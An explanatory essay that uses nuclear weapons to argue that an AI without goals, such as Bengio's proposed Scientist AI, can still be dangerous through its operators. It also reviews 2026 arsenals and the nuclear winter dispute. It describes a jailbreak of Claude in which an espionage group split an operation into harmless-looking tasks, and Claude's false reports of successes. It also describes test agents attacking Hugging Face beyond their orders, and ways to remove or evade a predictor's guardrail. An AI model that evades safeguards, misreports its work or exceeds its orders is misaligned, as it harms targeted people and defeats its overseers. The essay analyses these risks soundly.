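# Nuclear weapons as a precedent for catastrophic risk that comes entirely from human operators

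## The question: can a technology without goals endanger humanity?

Nuclear weapons have no goals, yet people have feared since 1945 that they could destroy civilisation. They mostly fear that a leader will order an attack or that an officer will misread a warning. Scientists tested the first nuclear weapon on 16 July 1945, and the United States used two against Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. Nobody has launched a nuclear strike since. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the 1945 test as humanity's first trial of a technology that could destroy civilisation.

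One strand of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, places the main danger in machines that pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning. Nobody knows how to specify a goal for an AI precisely enough to rule out everything people would object to. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to avoid being switched off and to gain power, because both would help it achieve that goal. A system much more capable than humans might succeed at both. Bengio and colleagues propose building powerful AI without goals. Their design, Scientist AI, would explain and predict.

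Nuclear warheads have no goals, yet they are among the most dangerous objects people have made. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI is safe if it has no goals.

### Agents, predictors and operators

An operator is a person, group or state that decides how to use a technology. A president who can order a nuclear launch is an operator, and so is a chemist who types a question into an AI system.

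An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals. Goal-directedness means choosing actions because one expects them to bring about a particular outcome. Bengio and colleagues test for it by asking whether a system prefers one state of its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program passes because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier (a program that sorts items such as photographs into categories) fails if its training rewards only accurate probabilities. But it does have a preference if its makers artificially give one category twice the weight of another, so a fairly small design decision can determine whether a system has goals.

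In the same paper, goal-directedness is one of three "pillars" of agency, along with intelligence and affordances (the range of things a system can do). According to the paper, an AI needs all three before humans could lose control of it in the ways described there, so removing any one would remove most of that risk.

A scientific predictor, also called non-agentic AI, is an AI that answers questions with explanations and probabilities and has no goals of its own. Scientist AI is a proposed system of this kind. If asked whether a new compound is toxic, it would return a probability and the reasons behind it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended system as "disinterested", meaning that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it, so the system has no stake in the result.

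People who write about nuclear war often conflate global catastrophes with existential risks. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, such as half, but leaves recovery possible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

### The argument and its limits

The nuclear case bears on AI through a short argument:

1. Nuclear arsenals have no goals.
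2. Nuclear arsenals carry a serious risk of global catastrophe, and perhaps of human extinction.
3. So the absence of goals does not make a technology safe.

Premise 1 is about hardware. A guided missile corrects its course towards a target, which looks a little like pursuing a goal, but the preference for that target belongs to the operator who chose it, and the missile would fly to different coordinates if given them. If we count the people who run an arsenal as part of it, then the arsenal does have goals, but so does a scientific predictor if we count its users. The comparison holds as long as we treat both sides the same way, either as machines alone or as machines together with the people who use them.

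Premise 2 is about risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, so a reader can accept it without believing that nuclear war is probable. Bengio and colleagues point out about AI that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

Nuclear arsenals have no goals and are dangerous, so it is false that every technology without goals is safe. This does not show that a scientific predictor is dangerous, since a kitchen thermometer has no goals either and threatens nobody. The argument also contains no number from which to estimate how likely a predictor is to cause harm. Concluding that a predictor is dangerous requires the further premise that it shares whatever makes an arsenal dangerous.

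The argument also doesn't contradict claims that one technology is safer than another. Bengio and colleagues write that understanding is "intrinsically safer than acting", which is a weaker claim than saying it is safe. A missile that picked its own targets would presumably be worse than one aimed by its operators. Someone can accept that nuclear arsenals are terrifying and still think that removing a machine's goals makes it less dangerous.

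The people who designed Scientist AI do not hold the general claim. Their 2025 paper lists ways a user could exploit the system, including to design bioweapons and propaganda, and warns that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. The mathematical safety argument in the 2026 paper covers harm that starts inside the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly put deliberate misuse by humans out of scope. The nuclear argument therefore applies to a looser version of their idea, which a reader might take from the phrase "safe by design", rather than to their own claims. It also directs attention to human misuse, which their proof sets aside and which states have been working on, in the case of nuclear weapons, for about eighty years.

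### The arsenals in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the rest were retired weapons that Russia and the United States are slowly dismantling. About 4,012 were deployed on missiles or at bases with aircraft. More than half of these, between 2,100 and 2,200, were on high operational alert on ballistic missiles, and nearly all of those were Russian or American.

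The global number of warheads is still falling, but only because of dismantling. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads over the year, although part of that increase comes from a reassessment of Russia's forces. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the press release for its yearbook, SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years as dismantling slows and new deployments speed up.

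No treaty has capped the two largest nuclear arsenals since New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia signed the treaty in 2010, and it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was the last in a line of agreements that began in 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the treaty expired, the United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep to the limits informally, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026).

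The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said that both governments saw a need for quick talks. Negotiations had still not begun by December, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated the older formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The editorial calls this useful but far too little, because the same three states, with France and Britain, have held a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

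The end of New START also made warheads harder to count, because Kristensen and Korda used to draw on official declarations under the treaty and now have to rely more on public information and their own estimates. Warhead counts show what operators could do and how fast, but not how likely anyone is to do it. For premise 2, the Shenzhen statement may be as informative as the counts, because in it the three governments with the largest arsenals publicly agree that using them would be a disaster.

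### Where the argument is open to attack

One objection concerns the severity of nuclear war. If a large war would kill hundreds of millions of people but leave survivors able to rebuild, nuclear weapons are evidence that a technology without goals can cause a global catastrophe, but not that it can cause extinction. That weaker conclusion still matters, because few people would call a technology safe if it could kill a large share of humanity. How severe a war would be depends largely on how much smoke from burning cities would cool the climate.

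The risk may not come only from humans, because armed forces have begun to put AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems, the networks that carry warnings and orders. The extent is secret. Kristensen and Korda report that AI is currently assumed to do mostly support work, such as predictive maintenance, training simulation and routine monitoring, and to stay out of targeting and launch decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), however, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command and control. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment. A commander under pressure might choose from a list of options that an algorithm drew up without considering one it left out.

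This worry weakens the argument less than it seems to. If a forecasting tool with no goals gave a wrong answer with high confidence and a frightened leader believed it, that would be a second example of a goal-free technology adding to the danger. The tool would also resemble a scientific predictor much more closely than a warhead does. Premise 1 would fail only if AI pursued its own goals inside the launch system. The Arms Control Association expects more agentic systems soon, so the premise could become less true with time. But one counterexample is enough, and Cold War arsenals were dangerous decades before any of this software existed.

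Human operators create plenty of risk even without software. In SIPRI's press release, Matt Korda warns that one can no longer assume leaders in increasingly authoritarian nuclear states will get accurate information in a crisis or act rationally.

The most important objection to using nuclear weapons as a precedent for AI is that a predictor doesn't closely resemble a bomb. A warhead can only destroy, whereas nearly all of a predictor's answers would be harmless or useful. Even a harmful answer would not hurt anyone directly, since somebody would still have to build the device or grow the pathogen. The predictor's designers also plan to add a filter that estimates each answer's chance of causing harm and blocks those above a set threshold. A bomb can have a lock, but it has no equivalent to filtering individual answers.

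On the other side, 80,000 Hours argues that AI which speeds up science could help a country, a group or even one individual create new weapons of mass destruction faster than institutions can respond. It notes that physicists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before Hiroshima. If that is the danger, a predictor seems less like the bomb than like the physics that led to it, because it would supply scientific knowledge on request. The guide cites a 2023 survey in which 73% of AI researchers felt substantial or extreme concern about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools. That figure is about AI in general rather than systems without goals, and it does not separate how likely respondents thought the scenario was from how bad they thought it would be.

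### Weapons that humans control and agents that they might not

Some people in the AI debate reject the nuclear comparison for the opposite reason, because they think it makes AI sound too manageable. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion in 2026 that international security rests on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons and make the final decision to kill. In his view, superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, would break that assumption because such systems would be agents with their own objectives, and no human would control what they did. Miotti advocates an international ban on building them, but the distinction he draws does not depend on the ban.

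Bengio and colleagues give a reason to think that the risk from a superintelligent agent differs in kind from the risk of nuclear war. Two nuclear states can keep the peace because each knows that attacking could lead to its own destruction. That reason for restraint would disappear if one side could destroy the other with near certainty, and they fear that a superintelligent agent would have this advantage over humans.

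This view is compatible with the numbered argument, because goal-directed superintelligence could be worse than nuclear weapons and a technology without goals could still be a grave danger. If superintelligent agents differ from weapons because no human controls them, then a scientific predictor that does nothing until somebody asks it a question is in the same category as weapons, provided that it works as designed. The experience of governing weapons should then apply better to the predictor than to the agents that most of the AI debate is about.

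Experience with nuclear weapons yields three remedies, all aimed at operators. Command and control consists of the people, procedures and devices that determine who, if anyone, can use a weapon. Deterrence prevents an action by threatening harm that outweighs the expected gain. Nonproliferation limits how many actors possess a dangerous technology. The question is whether each remedy would still work if the technology to be controlled were an AI that answers questions.

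## Scientist AI: a predictor whose goals come from its user

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, is developing Scientist AI at LawZero, a nonprofit where he is scientific director. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the ideas were mostly theoretical for now. The safety claims rest on different parts of the design, and a user can undo some of them but not others.

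### The parts of the design

The 2025 design has two components. The world model takes a set of observations and generates theories that could explain them, in the form of statements about what causes what. It does not settle on one theory but gives each a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ (simplicity of the theory) × (how well it predicts the observations)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Every extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so a theory with ten extra bits of hidden instructions would start with about a thousandth of the weight of the same theory without them. Bengio and colleagues use this to argue that the world model is unlikely to favour theories that contain a secret agenda.

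The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories according to their weights. Suppose two theories explain everything known about a new food additive equally well, but the additive damages the liver under only one of them. An ordinary neural network may assign all the probability to one theory, while the inference machine should return something near 50%. Nobody can compute the exact average for hard questions, so a neural network approximates it, and the approximation should improve with more computing power. Bengio and colleagues care about this improvement because they expect agents to become more dangerous as computing power grows.

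The predictor's honesty depends on how developers label its training data. Most text goes in as "somebody wrote this", and only things like verified proofs, program outputs and measurements go in as facts. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio gives the example of people who write that the Earth is flat. The predictor has to explain why they write it, and false beliefs are a better explanation than a flat Earth. Today's chatbots learn to continue human text, and Bengio thinks they pick up human drives such as self-preservation from it. The labelling should prevent that. However, the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues states what the labelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

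The predictor also has no memory between queries, so two identical queries get the same result no matter how many others came in between. It has nowhere to store the goal and the knowledge of its own situation that an agent needs to keep.

The claim that the predictor has no preferences rests mainly on its training objective, which scores the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data. Earlier proposals for question-answering AIs often rewarded accurate predictions about the future, which Bengio considers a serious flaw. Such a system could increase its reward by making the world easier to predict, and removing people would make it much easier.

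Some forecasts can make themselves true. If voters trusted an AI enough, its forecast that one candidate would win might cause that candidate to win, and so might a forecast for the rival. Either forecast would then be correct, so the predictor would in effect choose the winner. The designers want every question to have exactly one correct answer, so they would ask the predictor about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no effect, or ask what would happen if it gave a particular answer.

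The 2026 paper turns the safety argument into a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors with the same training score, whatever that score is. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a seriously harmful plan would need many wrong answers that all fit together, which is very unlikely to happen by accident, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but neither R nor C has been measured.

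### A loop that turns answers into actions

These claims are about the predictor on its own. Bengio and colleagues admitted in 2025 that a bad actor could still turn it into an agent, perhaps for military or economic purposes, by asking what to do and feeding the results back in. As a formula:

aₜ = the action a that maximises P(G | a, Oₜ)

Oₜ₊₁ = Oₜ + the result of aₜ

G is the user's goal and Oₜ is everything the user has observed up to step t. P(G | a, Oₜ) is the predictor's estimate of the chance of reaching the goal if the user takes action a. The user picks the action with the highest estimate, carries it out, adds the result to the observations and asks the predictor again.

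For example, the manager of a lake where trout have become scarce wants it to hold 10,000 adult trout within five years. The predictor has two theories, with weights invented for this example: anglers catch too many fish (0.6), or a lack of oxygen in the water kills the eggs (0.4). The manager asks the predictor about three actions.

| Action | Chance of success if overfishing is the cause | Chance of success if low oxygen is the cause | First answer | Answer a year later |
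|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban fishing | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Pump air into the water | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Release young trout | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The first answer for a fishing ban is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.46, which is slightly higher than the answer for pumping air. So she bans fishing. A year later a survey finds hardly any young fish. That result had a probability of 0.2 if overfishing was the problem and 0.9 if oxygen was. The weight of the overfishing theory therefore falls to (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.25, and the weight of the oxygen theory rises to 0.75. She adds the survey to her question and asks again. Pumping air now comes out well ahead, at 0.65, so she buys pumps. (To keep the sums short, the chances of success under each theory stay the same in the second year.)

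The table contains honest predictions and no recommendations. Now suppose a developer wants trout to stay scarce because a healthy stock would block his marina. He could ask the same questions, get the same probabilities and pick the option with the lowest one. The predictor works the same way for both users, and each supplies the goal by choosing the highest or lowest probability.

The predictor's lack of memory doesn't prevent any of this, because the manager's notes serve as its memory. Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, a goal and the ability to act. Here the predictor supplies the intelligence, and the manager supplies the other two.

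Suppose the manager had defined her goal as "the survey counts 10,000 trout". The action with the highest probability of achieving it might then be to put the survey nets next to a fish farm, and the predictor would report that probability accurately. The 2025 paper notes that when somebody asks for plans, the risks of goal-seeking systems could return even though nobody trained the predictor with a reward. The manager would still have chosen the goal, but the plan might use means she never considered. She can refuse a bad step if she carries out each one herself, but there may be nobody to refuse it if a program runs the loop and acts on the answers, a setup the same paper describes.

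### Which safeguards survive a copied predictor

The 2025 paper proposes a guardrail, security around the system, and law as remedies. The guardrail is a second copy of the predictor that blocks answers likely to cause harm. Because people disagree about what counts as harm, it would consider many plausible readings of a safety rule and could block an answer that looks dangerous under only some of them. The paper also requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks. In the 2026 version, the guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of not answering, and returns "no prediction" if the difference is too large. Bengio says that society should set that threshold.

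A guardrail that checks one question at a time could miss a harmful project that somebody had split into innocent-looking questions. The predictor's lack of memory makes such a project harder to catch, unless the company running it keeps records of who asked what. Bengio and colleagues' proof does not cover adversarial queries. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls, which seems right given that split questions could get past the guardrail.

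All of this assumes that users reach the predictor through somebody else's computer. A user who has the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI, can run the predictor without the guardrail, which sits in the software around it. Bengio concedes in the interview that somebody could remove the guardrail. The user could also have the predictor rank actions from most to least harmful, since the guardrail relies on the same network to estimate harm. Security around the system no longer helps, because somebody has already stolen the weights or the developer has published them.

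A copied predictor is still honest and still has no goals of its own, because training built these properties into its weights. They protect the holder from being deceived by it, but they don't protect the people the holder uses it to harm. Laws still offer some protection after a model is copied. A government can punish people who misuse the copy and restrict the chips they need to run a large model, but only if it can find them and has power over them.

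Another idea in the 2025 paper might protect better against misuse, although the paper proposes it for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues suggest that much research could use narrow versions of Scientist AI that cover only one field. A model that never learned about pathogens can't answer questions about them, no matter who has it. Someone could try to train it further, but that takes data and skill. However, a narrow model lacks much of what makes a general scientific predictor attractive, and medical researchers do need to ask about pathogens.

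### Bengio's position in 2026

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he could have explained his idea better. He had concentrated on predictors without agency, while the world was demanding agents and building them. He now plans to build an agent out of the predictor, and he expects it to keep the same safety guarantees. The agent would choose actions by asking how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal together. This is the lake manager's loop with a second condition added:

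aₜ = the action a that maximises P(G and S | a, Oₜ), where S is the safety goal

In such a system, the part that chooses actions might find questions that the guardrail gets wrong. Bengio says this would be hopeless to prevent if an adversary trained the acting part separately. He proposes training both as a single network and keeping the acting part away from cases where the guardrail's estimate is uncertain. He claims the resulting agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving any "challenging and harmful" goal of its own accord.

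That claim goes further than the published proof. The July 2026 version of the theory paper covers a single predictor and puts the safety of agents built on it outside its scope. The guarantees also hold only if developers train the system from scratch, which Bengio says would cost billions of dollars at full scale. Retraining an existing model would be much cheaper, and he thinks it would probably work well enough, but the guarantees would no longer apply.

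Even if Bengio is right about all of this, the guarantee doesn't cover misuse by people, as he says plainly. He now thinks a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably more likely than humans losing control of AI, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid losing control. He warns that advanced systems could become "tools of absolute power in the wrong hands". He therefore wants a treaty in which countries promise to develop AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others. The better his design works, the more the remaining danger resembles that of nuclear weapons, where the machine does what its operator wants and people worry about what the operator will do.

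### What operators gain from AI today

How much more harm a malicious operator could do with such a predictor depends on uplift, which is how much a tool raises a user's chance of completing a task compared with other available means. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence for laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so refusals should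 have hindered participants less than they would ordinary users.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With only nine successes among 153 people, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect.

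Other measures lean slightly towards the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

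These participants followed roughly the same loop as in the lake example. They sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images for the models to analyse. The models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A much stronger predictor would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, and an honest one would at least report low confidence when it was unsure. The trial therefore can't set an upper limit on how much such a predictor would help. But almost nobody in either group finished, which suggests that hands-on skill is a separate obstacle, and better answers might leave much of it in place. The results also provide little evidence about trained biologists with months to spend, who may be the more worrying users.

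In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed an espionage campaign by much more skilled operators. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The group got around the model's safeguards partly by splitting the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. A guardrail that checks each question separately could be bypassed in the same way. The model also sometimes reported successes it had not achieved.

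The campaign shows that operators can supply a hostile goal and have an AI do most of the work. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same group would have achieved with its usual tools. An AI that does 80% of the work doesn't necessarily make an attack 80% more likely to succeed. The account also comes from the company whose product the attackers used. The case is only indirect evidence about a scientific predictor, because Claude carried out actions as well as answering questions. A group using a predictor would need its own people or software to act on each answer, although a state may not find that software hard to write.

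### Agents that exceed their orders

In the espionage case, people chose the targets and used the AI for their own purpose. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was different. OpenAI was testing a large number of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when some of them attacked the platform.

OpenAI's staff chose to run the test and set the tasks, so human choices were part of the cause, but no operator ordered an attack on Hugging Face. A warhead can't choose its own target, and neither could a predictor that works as Bengio and colleagues intend, because it would only return a probability. The nuclear precedent therefore fits goal-free designs better than it fits the agents that companies were running in 2026, which can add dangers that their operators neither chose nor expected.

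## Nuclear winter: how much harm the arsenals could do

In a nuclear war, blast, burns and radiation would kill people in and around the targets, most of them within weeks. Hunger could kill far more over the next few years, including in countries that were not bombed, if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to cool the climate and ruin harvests. Scientists call this cooling nuclear winter, and it is the main reason to think that nuclear weapons could threaten humanity as a whole.

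CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026) announces a Stanford University lecture by Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied the subject since the early 1980s. According to the announcement, explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout would. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions. The announcement describes deaths from blast and burns as relatively easy to compute and deaths from environmental change as difficult to predict.

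In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated that a war in which 4,400 weapons hit the United States, Russia, China and several American allies would kill 360 million people directly. That is several times the death toll of the Second World War, but only about 5% of the world's population. Such a war would therefore be a global catastrophe only if it also caused many indirect deaths.

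### From a burning city to a failed harvest

The flash of a nuclear explosion sets fire to things kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings and gas lines. These fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air sucks in wind from all sides. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, lists the conditions for a firestorm that researchers derived from the mass fires of the Second World War: at least 1.3 square kilometres burning, half the buildings alight at once, little wind, and at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre of ground.

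The fires produce soot, and its effect depends on how high it rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks. In the stratosphere, which begins between about 10 and 18 kilometres up, there is no rain to remove it. Soot is dark, so it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further, and it can stay up for years. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools, rainfall decreases and growing seasons get shorter. The hot soot also damages the ozone layer, which lets more ultraviolet light through.

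Toon, Carl Sagan and three others, known as TTAPS after their initials, made the first well-known estimate in *Nuclear winter* (1983). They adapted models of volcanic eruptions to simulate wars of several thousand megatons. In many of their simulations, daylight fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. They thought that as little as 100 megatons exploded over major cities might cause months of freezing.

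These figures were rough because the first calculations assumed average sunlight for the whole year and treated land and ocean separately, which left out the seasons and much of the warmth that the oceans would give the land (Turco, Toon and colleagues, *Climate and Smoke*, 1990). Later government-funded studies predicted less extreme cold but still catastrophic freezing after a war between the superpowers (Ross, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, 2025).

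The link from high-altitude soot to cooling has the best support. Scientists who disagree about nearly everything else get similar cooling when they model the same amount of soot at the same height. However, the two main camps used the same climate model, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 provide a real-world check. Their smoke reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further, and it stayed there for months. But those fires put up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, and even a small nuclear winter would take around 5 million tonnes, or 250 times as much.

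### How many people would starve

The 2022 team used a climate model to calculate how six possible amounts of soot would change temperature, rain and sunlight. They fed the results into one model of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and another of ocean fisheries, then calculated how much food each country would have. The first five rows of the table cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers the war between Russia and the United States with its allies, which also includes attacks on China.

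| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Size of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 | 80% |

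In the smallest case, farmland cools by up to 1.5 °C and the world's main crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years. In the largest case, farmland cools by up to 14.8 °C and crop calories fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years.

The starvation figures also depend on assumptions about what people would do. The modellers assume that all food trade stops, that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country gives an adequate ration to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest.

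The result for the smallest war reflects the assumption that countries stop trading food more than it reflects the effects of soot. The same team calculated that ending trade would leave about 5% of people without enough food even if harvests stayed normal and farmers kept feeding grain to livestock. That is roughly 350 million people, more than the 255 million in the first row.

Better cooperation would help even in the much larger wars. If people shared food evenly across the world, ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing at home, there would be enough for everyone after 47 million tonnes of soot, the case in which the table shows 2.5 billion people without food. Perfect sharing after a nuclear war is hard to imagine, but how many people went without food would depend greatly on decisions made after the war. With 150 million tonnes of soot, there would not be enough food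 for everyone even if it were shared perfectly.

The calculation leaves out factors that could raise or lower its estimates. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, and people might eat seaweed or food grown without sunlight. But the models also omit shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage to crops from ultraviolet light.

### The dispute over soot

All of these estimates start with soot already high in the atmosphere. Scientists have argued for years about whether it would get there, mostly in the case of a small war. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Alan Robock and colleagues modelled a war in which 100 Hiroshima-size bombs were used on cities in the subtropics. These bombs would have less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals, yet the model showed years of cooling and reduced rainfall. A 2014 study of the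 same scenario by Michael Mills and colleagues, which Hess describes, predicted the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years.

Mills and his colleagues used an earlier estimate of 5 million tonnes of soot, based on population density and fuel per person, rather than simulating the fires. They placed the soot between 9 and 13.5 kilometres up to match simulations of the smoke from the bombing of Hamburg and from a large Canadian wildfire.

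Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, did simulate the fires, in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). Their fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the earlier estimate, but the vast majority of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. The effect on global temperature was small and lasted no more than five years, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot at the height Mills had used, they got much the same cooling as he did. The disagreement between the two groups is therefore almost entirely about the fire and the smoke plume, rather than how the climate responds to soot.

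Robock and two colleagues replied in 2019 that Reisner had modelled the wrong kind of city. The simulated target was a suburb of Atlanta, chosen partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to pick a foreign city. It had less than 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, far too little for a firestorm. They also objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, while the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours. Their other objection was that it left out the heat released when clouds form in rising smoke, which can carry the smoke higher.

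In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos team reran its fire simulation with more fuel. According to Hess, four times as much fuel only doubled the soot, and 72 times as much raised it about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. The team accepted that it had not produced a firestorm but argued that one was unlikely in cities built mostly of concrete, where collapsed buildings would smother the flames. It also said that it had overestimated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100 by assuming that all the burnt fuel became soot. It conceded that the role of clouds needed more research.

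A second American weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, then got results that partly support both positions. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), its researchers varied the amount of fuel that burned. With 1 gram per square centimetre, rain soon removed the soot and the global climate did not change. With 16 grams and 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies.

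The risk therefore depends mainly on how much of a modern city would burn. Toon and colleagues estimated in 2007 that the 50 most likely targets in India and Pakistan held between about 13 and 95 grams of fuel per square centimetre, which would put many of them in Livermore's dangerous range if most of it burned. But they got these numbers by halving figures from richer countries. Hess calls for surveys of the buildings themselves and for experiments on whether modern materials burn. Until somebody does that work, a nuclear winter after 100 small bombs is possible but unproven.

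Both sides have also questioned each other's motives. Ross, writing in the magazine of the Arms Control Association, points out that university scientists tend to predict severe cooling, while weapons laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, tend to doubt it. Some sceptics reply that many nuclear winter researchers have campaigned for arms control. Researchers' motives are not evidence about how high smoke rises. Affiliation also doesn't easily explain the Livermore result, in which a weapons laboratory found significant cooling under conditions its critics consider realistic.

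### Larger wars and newer evidence

The danger from a war between the United States and Russia is harder to dismiss, because it would involve many more cities and larger bombs. Hess reports that Reisner himself thinks a significant effect on the climate would require attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region. Two states with thousands of warheads could easily attack that many if they chose to target cities. But Reisner's simulations of a 100-kiloton bomb over Los Angeles or Chicago did not produce a firestorm, so larger bombs may not cause firestorms either.

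The estimate of 150 million tonnes of soot may well be too high. It assumes 4,400 weapons, more than the world's nuclear states had deployed in January 2026. The largest scenario in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, has 2,000. The review's committee thinks a state would more plausibly use about half of its arsenal than all of it. If a large war produced only about a tenth as much soot, more than 900 million people would still be without food, according to the table's row for 16 million tonnes. But if most of the soot stayed as low as it did in the Los Alamos simulations, rain would soon remove it, and even a large war might cool the climate only slightly.

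The National Academies committee examined every step from the first explosion to the effects on society. It considered two steps especially uncertain, the fires with their emissions and the human response. Uncertainty also accumulates from step to step, so a small uncertainty about fuel leads to a large one about famine. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not examine fallout, which was outside its assignment. As Ross notes, it mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. It recommended that research groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

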